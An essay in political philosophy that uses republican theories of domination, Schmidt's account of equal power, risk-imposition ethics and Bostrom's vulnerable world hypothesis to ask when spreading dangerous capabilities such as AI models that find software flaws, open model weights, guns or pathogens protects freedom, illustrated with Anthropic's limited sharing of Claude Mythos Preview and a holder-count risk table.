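# When Spreading a Dangerous Capability Protects Freedom and When It Does Not

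## Background: why spread power, and which technologies make that risky

An AI model that is very good at finding flaws in software is equally useful to people who repair flaws and people who break in through them. The company that trains it can publish it for anyone to use, share it with chosen defenders, or keep it. Anthropic, a US AI developer, faced this choice in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview and shared it with chosen defenders. Under Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, organizations responsible for widely used software, including Amazon Web Services, Apple and Cisco, got early access to the model as a "head start". Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and that, by the company's account, the model could find and exploit flaws on its own better than all but the most skilled human researchers. Two months later, Anthropic's *Expanding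 Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that the company was adding about 150 organizations.

Those numbers suggest that the program helped defenders somewhat. They don't show whether sharing was the right choice, because each of the three options leaves some people vulnerable to others. Publishing the model would have given it to criminals too. Keeping it would have left one company with a possible way into other people's systems. Sharing it let the company decide whose software got protection first, and small software projects outside the list had no say.

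One old answer to concentrated power is to spread it, so that people can resist anyone who tries to dominate them. It is much less clear that this works when the power lets a few people cause mass harm and is hard to defend against.

### Domination and the kindly master

The idea of freedom behind the old answer comes from republicanism, a tradition of political thought that began in ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. The Romans called a slave's dependence on a master's will *dominatio*. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), the philosopher Philip Pettit, who helped revive the tradition, defines domination as the power to interfere with someone's choices at will, or more or less at will, whether or not anyone uses that power. A person interferes with a choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (such as the same option with a penalty attached), misrepresenting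 it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Republicans understand freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has such uncontrolled power over one's choices.

The example of a slave with a kindly master separates this idea from its rivals. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) takes the example from the Roman writers. The master lets the slave do as he likes. If freedom only means that nobody interferes, this slave is free, or close to it. Republicans deny that he is free at all, since everything he does depends on his master's permission. In a variant from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry, a slave gets better at staying out of trouble by learning to read his master's moods. His life improves, but it would be strange to say that he is becoming freer. Pettit's modern parallel is an employer who can fire people at will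 and happens to let them speak their minds at election time.

An AI developer with a uniquely capable model may stand in a similar position toward everyone whose computers the model could break into. For republicans, this is a problem even if the developer is scrupulous and promises restraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) entry explains that they deny self-regulation by the powerful can even reduce domination, and that they count only outside checks. Pettit holds that people can be dominated without knowing it, but that the stronger party must be aware of its power. A developer could therefore dominate a hospital that has never heard of its model, but only once the developer knows what the model can do.

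How closely the developer resembles a slave master depends on those outside checks. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes an earlier formula of Pettit's, under which domination requires a capacity to interfere "with impunity and at will". A company that broke into a hospital's network would be committing a crime, and in a country with working courts it could not count on getting away with it, so the developer does not have a slave master's power. But domination comes in degrees, and criminal law is a weaker check on a government, or on anyone who can hide the intrusion or works from abroad.

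Some philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, doubt that the concept of domination adds anything to an account of how secure people are against interference. They suggest that a master who will almost certainly never interfere takes away almost no freedom. Pettit replies that it matters how a society makes interference unlikely. It can make the master kinder or reduce his power, but only reducing his power makes anyone freer. The dispute matters for a decision about an AI model. Someone who agrees with Carter and Kramer can settle for a trustworthy developer, if there is one, while someone who agrees with Pettit has to disperse or bind the power even if the developer is trustworthy.

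Pettit considers people protected enough when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference based on someone's power to interfere with them. People who pass this test can still be in danger. Bad weather and disease dominate nobody, because no one's will is behind them, and the same is presumably true of a germ that escapes from a careless laboratory. A plan for spreading a technology must therefore be judged both by whom it leaves at another's mercy and by how many people are likely to be hurt as a result, whether by accident or malice.

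### Two routes to protection, and the case for diffusion

Pettit distinguishes two routes to non-domination. The first, reciprocal power, gives people enough power of their own to resist or answer anyone who might interfere with them. The second, constitutional provision, uses law and a public authority to take the power of uncontrolled interference away from everyone, and citizens control that authority. Pettit prefers the constitutional route.

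People who fear concentrated AI power often favor diffusion, the spread of a capability to many independent holders, because it creates reciprocal power. If several firms and governments have models of similar strength, the others can respond when one of them makes a threat. A bank with a comparable model can search its own systems and fix the flaws that a hostile holder would have used. Diffusion also makes users less dependent on any one supplier. A business with only one AI supplier has to accept that supplier's prices and rules, and the risk of being suddenly cut off. If it has a dozen suppliers to choose from, or a copy of the model on its own machines, it can leave, much as a worker with other job offers has less to fear from an employer who can fire at will. And no single holder could coerce everyone, since the others could resist it, separately or together.

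The weakness of the constitutional route in this area gives the case for diffusion some further support. Hamilton, writing about digital advertising and social media algorithms, argues that even strong states have trouble holding the companies behind them to account, because these companies work across borders and innovate faster than states can regulate. The companies' users have little "antipower", Pettit's early term for the ability to exercise reciprocal power over those who govern one's life. Hamilton wants better ways to hold algorithms and their makers accountable and doesn't argue for distributing the technology, so his evidence supports diffusion only indirectly.

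*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) raises a harder problem, that of a hypothetical superintelligent system with authority to govern. The usual republican remedy for a dominating institution is to reform it through tighter mandates, restructured oversight or new officials. When the domination comes from the gap in capability itself, this remedy "loses its target", because human overseers would need the practical ability to override an agent that, by hypothesis, outperforms them. The paper concludes that republican theory needs new work here, which is much more cautious than proposing to give everyone the capability. But a reader could easily move from one to the other, since closing the gap looks like the solution if the gap is the problem.

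### Open weights

The most thorough form of diffusion in AI is the release of open weights. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine how a trained model turns an input into an output. A developer can keep them on machines it controls and sell access to the model, which lets it log requests, refuse them, suspend accounts or replace the model overnight. If the developer publishes the weights instead, anyone can download them, run the model on their own hardware and train it further, including training it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

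A developer can't undo the release of a model. It can take down the download page, but it can't delete the copies on other people's disks, and anyone with a copy can make more. A developer that holds a model back can still release it later, which is some reason to wait when the danger is unclear. In the meantime, though, people without the model stay dependent on those who have it.

The awkward part is that the protection against the developer comes from the same irreversibility. Pettit compares a free choice to a set of open doors with no doorkeeper in a position to close any of them. A model that its maker could recall would leave the doorkeeper in place. Users of open weights escape the developer's control because the developer has lost control, and that loss covers the people who will misuse the model as well. (It also equalizes less than the word "open" might suggest. Running a large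 model well takes expensive hardware and some skill, so a download is worth more to a government or a big firm than to a private person.)

A capability can also spread without its developer deciding to release it. Thieves can copy model weights that the developer meant to keep private, and rivals can train models of similar ability. In those cases the developer is choosing only how long a restriction lasts and what defenders do in that time.

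### Attack advantage and scale of harm

Most capabilities, such as better translation software, can be spread without alarm. The hard cases involve offense-dominant technology, where an attack takes far fewer resources (money, time and skill) than the defense needed to stop it. If stopping a $100 attack takes $10,000 of defense, an attacker with the same tools and budget as the defender is far ahead.

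Offense dominance is relative, so an offense-dominant technology isn't necessarily one that a lone individual can use. A missile can be much cheaper than the shield that would stop it and still cost far more than anyone but a state can afford.

Attack advantage threatens freedom as well as safety. Reciprocal power protects people best when it includes the power to ward off an attack. Where attack is much easier than defense, people may hold equal power and still live at one another's mercy, which the philosopher Andreas Schmidt calls mutual domination.

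Attack advantage is different from the amount of harm that one successful attack does, though the two are easy to confuse. A pocketknife gives an attacker a large advantage on cost, because it sells for a few dollars, while protecting every pedestrian from a sudden stabbing would take body armor or a bodyguard for each of them. But a society can live with millions of pocketknives, because one attack wounds one person, or a few, and then the attacker has to deal with bystanders and the police.

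A computer virus, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, is nearly the reverse case. One release can reach millions of computers and cause very large harm. It is less clear whether attack takes fewer resources than defense, because a fix can be copied as easily as the virus. Once someone has written the fix, protecting each additional machine takes almost no extra work, provided its owner installs it. Owners can also restore much of what they lose from backups, but some harm is permanent, such as the death of a patient because a hospital's systems were down.

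A contagious pathogen can have both properties. It spreads from person to person without further effort by the attacker, but the defense does not copy itself. People have to develop a vaccine, manufacture every dose and vaccinate each person while the infection continues to spread. The risk also depends heavily on how hard it would be to obtain a pathogen that is both deadly and highly contagious.

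Punishment after the fact is much of the reason knives are tolerable, but it does much less to prevent mass harm. It comes too late for the victims and doesn't deter an attacker who doesn't mind being caught or dying. The danger of spreading pocketknives depends roughly on how the average holder behaves, while the danger of spreading a pathogen depends on how the worst holder behaves, and the worst of a million people is likely to be worse than the worst of ten.

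A model that finds software flaws is closer to the virus than to either of the others. A flaw in a widely used program exposes many systems to attack at once, but knowing about it also lets the program's maintainers repair it for everyone. Each of the 10,000 flaws that Anthropic reported was a possible way in for an attacker. Reporting them makes people safer only to the extent that maintainers repair them and the repairs reach users before an attacker with a similar model does.

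### The questions in order

Whether to spread a particular capability depends on six questions. Their order matters because there is little point in deciding who should get a technology first if defending against it takes so few resources that everyone may as well have it at once.

1. Does equal power protect people here? It might let them block an attack, or only let them hit back afterwards.
2. How many holders are too many? A very small share of people willing to do enormous harm can be enough, a worry that the philosopher Nick Bostrom develops in his vulnerable world hypothesis.
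3. Does the technology favor attack? The answer may differ from one use to another, and between the week after someone discovers a weakness and the year after.
4. Can defense catch up? Defensive acceleration, a program that the programmer Vitalik Buterin proposed, depends on the answer being yes for enough technologies.
5. Who should get the capability, and when? Between publication and secrecy there are arrangements like Anthropic's, in which selected defenders go first.
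6. Who checks those who restrict it? Pettit observes that any state able to protect its citizens from domination probably has enough power to dominate them itself, and a company or agency that can keep a powerful technology from everyone else raises the same difficulty.

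## Testing whether equal power makes people free

Advocates of spreading a dangerous capability assume that people will leave each other alone if they can hurt each other equally badly. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes started from a similar equality but expected it to lead to conflict. He argues in chapter 13 that people are roughly equal by nature because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by plotting in secret or by joining with others in the same danger.

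Hobbes argues that this equality makes people fear each other. People with equal abilities have equal hopes of getting what they want, so two people who want the same thing become enemies. Each knows that the other may attack, so the most reasonable precaution is to attack first, which Hobbes calls anticipation. Even people who would be happy to live modestly have to think this way, because they could not survive for long "by standing only on their defence".

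If people could reliably defend themselves, it would matter much less that their neighbors were as strong as they were. The equals Hobbes describes fear one another because attack beats defense and a secret plot gives the victim no warning.

Hobbes also thought that people could be at war without fighting. He compared war to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. Republicans similarly think that power makes people unfree even when nobody uses it. Hobbes was not a republican, since his remedy for the fear was a sovereign strong enough to overawe everyone, whom a republican would call a master. But his picture of equals who live in fear is a problem for any republican who wants to protect people by giving them all the same power.

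### What equal power lets people control

Until recently, nearly all theorists of domination thought domination required unequal power, as Callum Zavos MacRae recounts in *Does domination require unequal power?* (2024). Some included the inequality in their definitions. Others thought their definitions implied it, because someone who can hurt you as badly as you can hurt them can keep your power in check by threatening to retaliate.

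Andreas Schmidt rejects this in *Domination without Inequality?* (*Philosophy & Public Affairs*, 2018). He asks what people can do with their equal power when someone sets out to interfere with them. They have preventive control if they can stop the interference beforehand, as a householder can by locking the door against a burglar. They have abortive control if they can end it once it has begun, for example with an alarm that brings the police within minutes. They have responsive control if they can only answer it afterwards, by retaliating or having the attacker punished, for example with a camera that identifies the burglar the next morning.

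Responsive control is the least dependable of these. It comes after the interference, so it can prevent interference only by deterring the attacker, who has to know that a response is likely, believe that it will hurt, and care about that. Schmidt points out that purely responsive control therefore fails against irrational actors. The camera won't deter a burglar who is too drunk to think about it, but the locked door will still stop him.

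Schmidt also holds that control is weak when using it requires a large sacrifice. Suppose a tenant can keep her landlord from walking into her apartment only by hiring a guard for a month's wages. She has preventive control in a sense, but she will seldom use it, and the landlord knows this. Likewise, if retaliating would ruin the victim too, an attacker may reasonably doubt that the victim will do it.

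Schmidt's Wild West is a place where people have perfectly equal power and none of this control. Everyone there is such a good shot that whoever fires first almost certainly kills. Nobody avenges the dead, and no law allows anyone to prosecute the killer. A resident can't block or interrupt an attack, and he can't retaliate once he is dead. He could shoot first, as Hobbes would advise, but this protects him only by killing someone who may have meant no harm, and it can't protect both of them. Each resident stays alive only as long as all the others let him. Schmidt concludes that the residents dominate one another.

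In another of his cases, Symmetrical Destruction, each of two people can destroy the other, but would die too. There is still no preventive or abortive control. The certainty of dying restrains each of them, much as a response that never failed to come would. This is a strong restraint on anyone who wants to live, but it does nothing to stop someone who doesn't. It is also useless against smaller wrongs, because carrying out the threat would harm the victim far more than the wrong itself. If one of the two starts stealing from the other, the thief is unlikely to believe a threat to end both their lives over it.

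Mutually assured destruction, the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union, was the closest real example of this. Neither side could reliably stop the other's missiles or call them back after launch. In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting their missile defenses, partly so that neither would come to think it could attack and survive the retaliation. The control each side had was almost entirely responsive, and it depended on keeping enough weapons safe from a first strike, for example on submarines, and on having someone left to give the order.

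The standoff did not end in nuclear war, which is a point in its favor. Each side was also restrained by the other's weapons, an external check that gave better protection than a kind master's goodwill. But this check worked only through a few leaders' judgment of what they stood to lose, and everyone else's survival depended on that judgment being correct. By Schmidt's test, this is still mutual domination, though milder than in the Wild West.

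### Guns for everyone, for some or for nobody

Supporters of private gun ownership often argue that a gun makes a weak person the equal of a strong one. Schmidt examines this argument by comparing a society that prohibits private guns with one where some people own them and one where everybody does.

Where only some people own guns, the unarmed live at the mercy of the armed. Arming everybody removes that inequality, but people can still be shot, because a gun mostly lets its owner shoot first or shoot back. Equal ownership therefore moves a society toward the Wild West. Prohibition does best by Schmidt's standard because it takes the power away from everyone. People can still attack each other with fists and knives, but victims can more easily run away and bystanders can more easily step in.

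A real country with widespread gun ownership is much less extreme than the Wild West. Shooters miss, victims survive, and the police catch many of the killers. These differences reduce how much armed citizens dominate each other. Most of them come from courts, hospitals and police forces, so the equal distribution of guns protects people's freedom less than it seems to.

Schmidt makes exceptions for serious institutional failure. If the police can't or won't protect a group of people, for instance, guns may be their best protection, and disarming them could leave them more dominated. He also warns that the state that enforces the ban may itself come to dominate people.

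The comparison also depends on the ban working. If only law-abiding people obey it, equal ownership becomes unequal ownership, and the people who still have guns are the worst ones to have them. This is already a serious problem with guns, even though the police can find and confiscate them one at a time. Nobody can recall open weights, so prohibition in Schmidt's sense is probably no longer possible for them, which leaves only the choice between equal and unequal ownership.

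### Weapons that are harder to stop than guns

Schmidt's test can also be applied to offense-dominant technology, which goes beyond his own cases. By definition, blocking an attack with such technology or cutting it short takes a lot of resources. If control that takes a lot of resources is weak, people who hold equal shares of the technology have little preventive or abortive control over one another and can rely only on deterrence.

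Suppose two people have $10,000 each, an attack costs $100, and stopping one attack costs $10,000. Each of them can afford to launch a hundred attacks and to stop one. Giving them both twice as much money changes this to two hundred attacks and two defenses, so they are no better protected against each other than before. The same would be true if someone gave both of them a better version of the same weapon. What would help is a cheaper defense. (The sums assume that every attack needs its own defense. Equal shares protect people much better where one fix can serve everybody, as in software.)

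Anonymity removes deterrence as well. If nobody knows who carried out an attack, the courts can't punish the attacker, and the victim can't retaliate or may retaliate against the wrong person. In Schmidt's Wild West, killers go unpunished because there is no law. An attacker who can hide goes unpunished even where the law works well, so a cheap, hard-to-stop and anonymous weapon could recreate those conditions there for the kinds of attack it makes possible. Hobbes had a version of this in mind when he listed secret plots among the ways the weak can kill the strong.

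How well deterrence works is a matter of degree. Few attackers can be sure of staying hidden, and someone who sees a one-in-three chance of getting caught may decide not to attack. Deterrence can also work for a long time among a handful of governments that watch each other closely. It is less reliable against people who can't be traced or don't care what happens to them. The extreme case is Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual," the few people who would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them.

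Equal holders of such a weapon may also have a reason to use it early. If the victim of a first strike can't retaliate, waiting is dangerous, and each side knows the other sees this. The nuclear powers spent heavily on submarines and hardened silos so that they could retaliate after a first strike. Private people with a copied file or a home laboratory have no comparable protection, although they also have fewer enemies who would want to strike them first.

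### Whether equals can dominate each other

MacRae agrees with Schmidt that residents of the Wild West hold arbitrary power over one another, but unlike Schmidt, he denies that this is domination. He gives three reasons for keeping the older view that domination requires unequal power.

MacRae first notes that theorists usually describe domination as subordination, servitude or mastery, as a denial of equal status, and as a condition in which people can't stand tall or have to ingratiate themselves with someone stronger. None of this seems to fit the Wild West, where nobody is anybody's master. He adds that the concept has been useful because it explains what is wrong with the kindly master, the decent husband in a patriarchal society and the benevolent despot. Inferior status seems central to what those cases share, and a concept that also covers equals no longer identifies it. His last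 reason is that most theorists take domination to be always objectionable, at least on the face of it. He thinks we can imagine equals with arbitrary power over each other where it would be strange for anyone to complain.

The first reason is only partly convincing. People in the Wild West do have to ingratiate themselves, or at least take great care not to offend anyone, since any offended neighbor might shoot. Everyone faces this pressure, so it doesn't mark anyone as inferior, but that may be little comfort to a resident who can't speak his mind.

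The point about the standard cases is stronger. A slave with a kindly master can complain about his master's power and also about ranking below him, and Schmidt's definition covers only the first complaint. MacRae claims that theorists who accept that equals can dominate each other have to revise the concept of domination much more than they have realized. He doesn't say that Schmidt's view is incoherent, and he allows that arbitrariness may explain which inequalities of power are unjust.

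Another way to save the link with inequality is to argue that Schmidt's examples involve unequal power after all. Andreas Bengtson did so in 2022, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination. His argument might be that the gunmen are equal only until one of them draws. But if equality can vanish that quickly, it protects people poorly, which is still Schmidt's practical point.

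Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* bears on the dispute, though he doesn't discuss Schmidt's cases there. He argues against the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who thinks the basic complaint in politics is about subordination, or ranking below another person in a social hierarchy. Pettit treats having less power than others as a matter of subordination, and his definition of domination doesn't require that you lack the same power over the agent who can interfere with you. He also reports, without objecting, Kolodny's description of the complaint about alien power as one that applies whether the power is superior, inferior or equal. This favors Schmidt. It also suggests that MacRae wants the word "domination" to capture, in part, what Kolodny calls subordination. If so, the two sides disagree partly about which of two real evils should have the name.

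Pettit's examples fit MacRae better. He says that without laws, domination would be rife because some people would have "an asymmetric power of interference" over others. He doesn't consider the possibility, raised by Hobbes, that people would have equal power over each other and that this would be just as frightening.

Pettit's standard of security is more telling. He holds that citizens' security against interference should be both adequate and equal, and people in the Wild West have only equal security. They also fail half of Pettit's test of looking one another in the eye, because they may have no reason to defer to anyone but they have good reason to be afraid. So even if Pettit sided with MacRae about the word, he could not accept that giving people equal shares of a weapon nobody can stop makes them free.

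If MacRae is right, people in this position can complain that they are insecure, but not that anyone dominates them. They are as likely to be killed as before and have as much reason to plan their lives around avoiding it. Someone who wants to spread a dangerous capability could then argue that spreading it ends domination and that people should accept the remaining danger in exchange. Most people would probably reject that trade if the danger was mass death. If it was a higher rate of fraud, they might prefer it to depending on a single company. On Schmidt's account, the argument fails before we weigh the danger, because spreading a weapon like this one replaces one dominator with many.

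The dispute may matter less in practice than in theory, because diffusion rarely makes people equal. MacRae can agree that someone with better hardware and more skill may dominate others with the same model. Some people can't hold a share of the power at all. For example, a small child in a town full of armed adults gains nothing from a policy of arming everyone.

### Whether a lone attacker dominates

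If a million people can download a capability for mass harm, it sounds odd to say that each of us now has a million masters. Dorothea Gädeke (2020) discusses a smaller version of this puzzle in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, in which a mugger in a park points a gun at you and demands your valuables. You are at his mercy, and Pettit counts this as domination.

Gädeke asks whom the mugger dominates. If the capacity to interfere is enough, he dominates everyone in the park whom he could shoot, including a sunbathing man who hasn't noticed him. This seems far too broad. But if he dominates only the person he is pointing the gun at, then domination begins with an actual threat, which is already interference, and the concept of domination adds nothing to that of interference. Pettit narrows the group by requiring that the mugger have the capacity ready to use, so a gun he left at home doesn't count,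 and that he be aware of the people he could attack. Gädeke thinks this leaves the dilemma in place.

She solves this by arguing that domination needs a social structure behind it. A slaveholder's power comes from laws that give him ownership and help him enforce it. Informal norms can also create such power, as in a society where people don't take women's complaints about rape seriously. These structures systematically empower some people and disempower others. An attacker who merely has an opportunity has a different and less stable kind of power. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's illustration of her view, a man who has just escaped from slavery robs an elderly slaveholder. He has power over the slaveholder for the moment, but it would be perverse to call him the dominator.

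Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, uses the same idea to answer Kolodny's charge that republicans find domination everywhere. If domination requires a robust asymmetry built into society, then you aren't dominated merely because anyone could interfere with you at any time. On this account, the many people who could attack you if a dangerous capability spread widely would be a problem of crime and safety, not domination.

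Pettit disagrees. In a footnote to *Domination and Subordination*, he says that someone who generally has little power can still dominate you by taking advantage of a chance opportunity, as a mugger does. He avoids the conclusion that everyone dominates everyone by distinguishing domination from the risk of it. You are dominated when a particular agent could choose to interfere with you now. If it is only possible that some agent will gain that power later, you face a risk of domination, which should worry you in proportion to how likely it is.

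This distinction counts against releasing a mass-harm capability. Before the release, a stranger across town might one day become able to hurt you. Once he has the capability and knows what he could do to you with it, he can already hurt you, even if his intentions have not changed.

Cécile Laborde's explanation of why ordinary criminals don't make everybody unfree is the most useful one for judging a new technology. *Being Free, Feeling Free* (Laborde 2024) argues that a person's will dominates others when laws and social norms robustly empower it. A slaveholder can expect other people to help him or look away. A mugger in a society with an effective rule of law has reason to expect punishment and no good reason to expect allies, so it would be irrational for him to act on his wishes. Some muggers will still succeed, but Laborde thinks we can leave them out when we ask whether people are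 free.

She adds an intermediate category for societies where the protection is patchy. A police officer who wants to terrorize a black man may have colleagues who will cover for him, depending on who is on duty and what they believe. His potential victims are unfree in proportion to how likely he is to find such support. A slave's unfreedom, by contrast, doesn't depend on how likely his master is to turn cruel.

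Laborde's reassurance about muggers rests on two assumptions that a cheap weapon of mass harm would undermine. The first is that few people can subject others to their will by their own strength, without at least the passive help of others. She sets aside giants with superhuman abilities as fantastical, and notes in passing that powerful states may be able to dominate without supporting norms. A technology that let one person kill thousands would give a private individual some of the same independence. The second assumption is that punishment makes attacks irrational. This is another form of responsive control, and it fails when the attacker can hide or doesn't mind dying.

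Laborde doesn't draw this conclusion, and her definition may not let her call such an attacker a dominator, because a weapon is neither a law nor a norm. Gädeke would almost certainly refuse to call him one. But whatever his power should be called, nobody could leave him out of the account as Laborde leaves out the mugger.

### Imposing a risk on people who have no say

Like the people who hold the weapon, the person who decides to spread it may dominate others. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, argue that exposing people to a risk can dominate them even if the harm never happens.

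One of their cases comes from Chandler, Arizona, where Google was testing self-driving cars on public streets. In 2018 some residents slashed the cars' tires and threw rocks at them. A car had nearly hit one couple's ten-year-old son, and the mother complained that nobody had asked them whether they wanted to be "part of their beta test". Maheshwari and Nyholm think the family had grounds to complain even though no car injured the boy, because the company and the state officials who had approved the tests, not the residents, controlled how safe the street was.

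They rely on Pettit's earlier formula for domination, "with impunity and at will". People who impose a risk fit this formula to the extent that they can impose it for their own reasons and without serious penalty. A terrorist who endangers a group of people even once dominates them, though in other cases a single exposure may be too slight to count as domination and may only leave people vulnerable to it.

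Maheshwari and Nyholm extend this to equals. They imagine two drunk drivers on the same road. Neither driver has a higher status, but each puts the other's life at risk, which Maheshwari and Nyholm call a dominating imposition of risk between equals. This gives Schmidt some support through a different argument, but the support is limited because they also list differences in power among the core features of the cases they have in mind, and they don't answer objections like MacRae's in any detail. The two drivers clearly wrong each other, but whether they also dominate each other depends on the same dispute about the concept of domination.

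An obvious objection is that the account counts too much as domination. Sober drivers also endanger each other every day, and someone who throws a frisbee in a park endangers the people nearby. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that these activities may involve some domination, but that this is only a reason against them, which the benefits usually outweigh. The reply is reasonable, but it is in some tension with their claim that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a social system or personal interaction that involves no domination. They would probably do better to ask how much domination an activity involves and what people get in return.

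Driving is a useful comparison for dangerous technology, since drivers hold roughly equal power to kill each other and most people accept this. They accept it because the danger is heavily controlled. Drivers can brake and swerve, the state licenses them and takes licenses away, the police can usually identify a car that has hit someone, and one reckless driver can't kill a whole city. Nearly everyone also benefits from the roads. A technology with none of these features would share little with driving except that everyone was allowed to use it.

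By Maheshwari and Nyholm's standard, spreading a capability to protect freedom may itself be a form of domination. A developer that publishes the weights of a model that makes mass harm easier raises a risk for billions of people who had no part in the decision, even if it aimed to give up its own power over others. (Maheshwari and Nyholm don't discuss AI models, so this extends their view.) Keeping the model can also impose a risk, for instance on hospitals that could have used it to repair their systems, so either way the developer decides how much danger other people face.

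Maheshwari and Nyholm don't think that compensation solves this, because someone who is paid may stay just as dependent on the people who endanger him. They would rather give those who bear the risk a role in the decision and the means to contest it, and have institutions check those who impose the risk. They leave open how this would work in a particular case. It is hard even with a few thousand residents and a fleet of test cars, when officials know who lives on the affected streets and can stop the tests if the residents object. It is harder with a downloadable weapon, because the people at risk may live anywhere and would need to be heard before the release.

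## Estimating the danger from the number of holders

Almost everyone who could download a weapon of mass harm would leave it alone. Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that this may not prevent a catastrophe, because if enough people are able to cause one, some of them will want to.

He compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. So far most balls have been white (beneficial) or gray (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The vulnerable world hypothesis says that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default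 condition". A world in that condition has three features:

- Limited preventive policing. States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to carry out illegal acts, even acts that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
- Limited global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where states see their vital security interests at stake.
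- Diverse motivations. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual, who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen percent is now about 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, it is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. In the Great Depression, world GDP fell by an estimated 15 percent or less and mostly recovered within a few years. An attack that killed a million people would fall far short of the threshold, so a technology can be much too dangerous to spread without making the hypothesis true.

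Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, it does not mean that civilization is doomed, since a world with far stronger policing and global governance would no longer be in the default condition.

### Easy nukes

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which makes atomic bombs possible. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult to produce. In his main thought experiment, Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and some glass had been enough.

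In his telling, Szilard can't keep the secret. To persuade colleagues not to publish, he has to tell them why, which spreads the idea further. If the government closes the physics departments, the physicists wonder what the danger is, and some of them work it out. Scientists abroad discover it independently. In the optimistic scenario, after the first few cities are destroyed, governments confiscate glass and batteries, raid private homes and execute people on the spot for possessing the wrong materials. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb.

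In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calculates that the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost about $50,000 if bought as electricity. Nuclear weapons therefore stay out of private hands mostly because the material is hard to make, not because the energy is expensive. People had no way of knowing about that difficulty until they understood a good deal of nuclear physics, which makes the real outcome look luckier.

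### Many weak attackers or two strong ones

Easy nukes are an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely in the default condition.

The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilization. Suppose five semi-skilled people have to work for a year to produce one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive this, although a well-funded terrorist group would become much more dangerous. If the same work could instead produce a biological agent that kills billions after a single release, only one group would have to succeed, and he expects civilization would probably not last more than a few years. At the other extreme, a bomb that destroys one city can't devastate civilization alone,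 but if anyone could make one, hundreds of people might each destroy a city independently.

A weapon can be dangerous even when the public cannot get it. In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors can devastate civilization and have a strong incentive to do it. Bostrom's "safe first strike" example imagines a Cold War in which submarines are easy to track and one nuclear explosion destroys other weapons over a much wider area, so whoever attacks first survives almost unharmed. Both superpowers would be equally powerful, and each would have good reason to fear waiting.

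Limiting the number of holders works well against easy nukes but poorly against a safe first strike, where even two holders are too many. A handful of states able to launch a first strike would not be very alarming if only one in a million of those with the ability would ever want to. It becomes alarming when the incentives appeal to normal people, such as a president who believes that the other side is about to shoot.

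How close the real Cold War came to this is in dispute. Bostrom cites one estimate, based on near misses, that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war, while scholars such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller hold that the probability was always very low. (His typology has two more entries, which depend less on who holds a weapon. Type-0 covers technologies with a hidden risk that ruins everyone by accident, and Type-2b covers harms like a much worse global warming, to which a great many people each contribute a little.)

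### The arithmetic of many holders

For Type-1 dangers, the risk grows with the number of holders. Suppose N people hold a capability, a fraction f of them will try to cause mass harm with it, and each attempt succeeds with probability s. The expected number of successful attacks is N × f × s. If the holders act independently, the chance that none of them succeeds is (1 − fs)^N, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − fs)^N.

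Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred. The figures below set this fraction, f, at exactly one in a million and assume that every attempt succeeds.

| Holders | Expected attacks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically certain |

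Ten thousand holders would probably never carry out an attack, but a billion would carry out about a thousand, which with easy nukes would mean the destruction of a thousand cities. For a billion holders to be as safe as ten thousand, f, the fraction who would attack, would have to fall to one in 100 billion, which is less than one person among the roughly 8 billion alive.

These figures treat f as a one-time chance, but the risk recurs every year that a capability stays in circulation. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) extends the same formula over time. If each holder has a small yearly probability p of triggering a catastrophe, the median time until the first one is about 0.7 divided by N × p. If p is one in a million, the median is 70 years with ten thousand holders and about six hours with a billion.

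To get a realistic number of holders, Sotos counted people who publish on genetic techniques and found almost 180,000 authors with five or more such articles in eight years. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses Sotos's formula to estimate the time until someone creates a civilization-ending plague. The median is 3.8 years if 180,000 people each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating one. The paper also considers that an attack might take a lot of capital. With only 2,755 capable holders, the median rises to 251 years.

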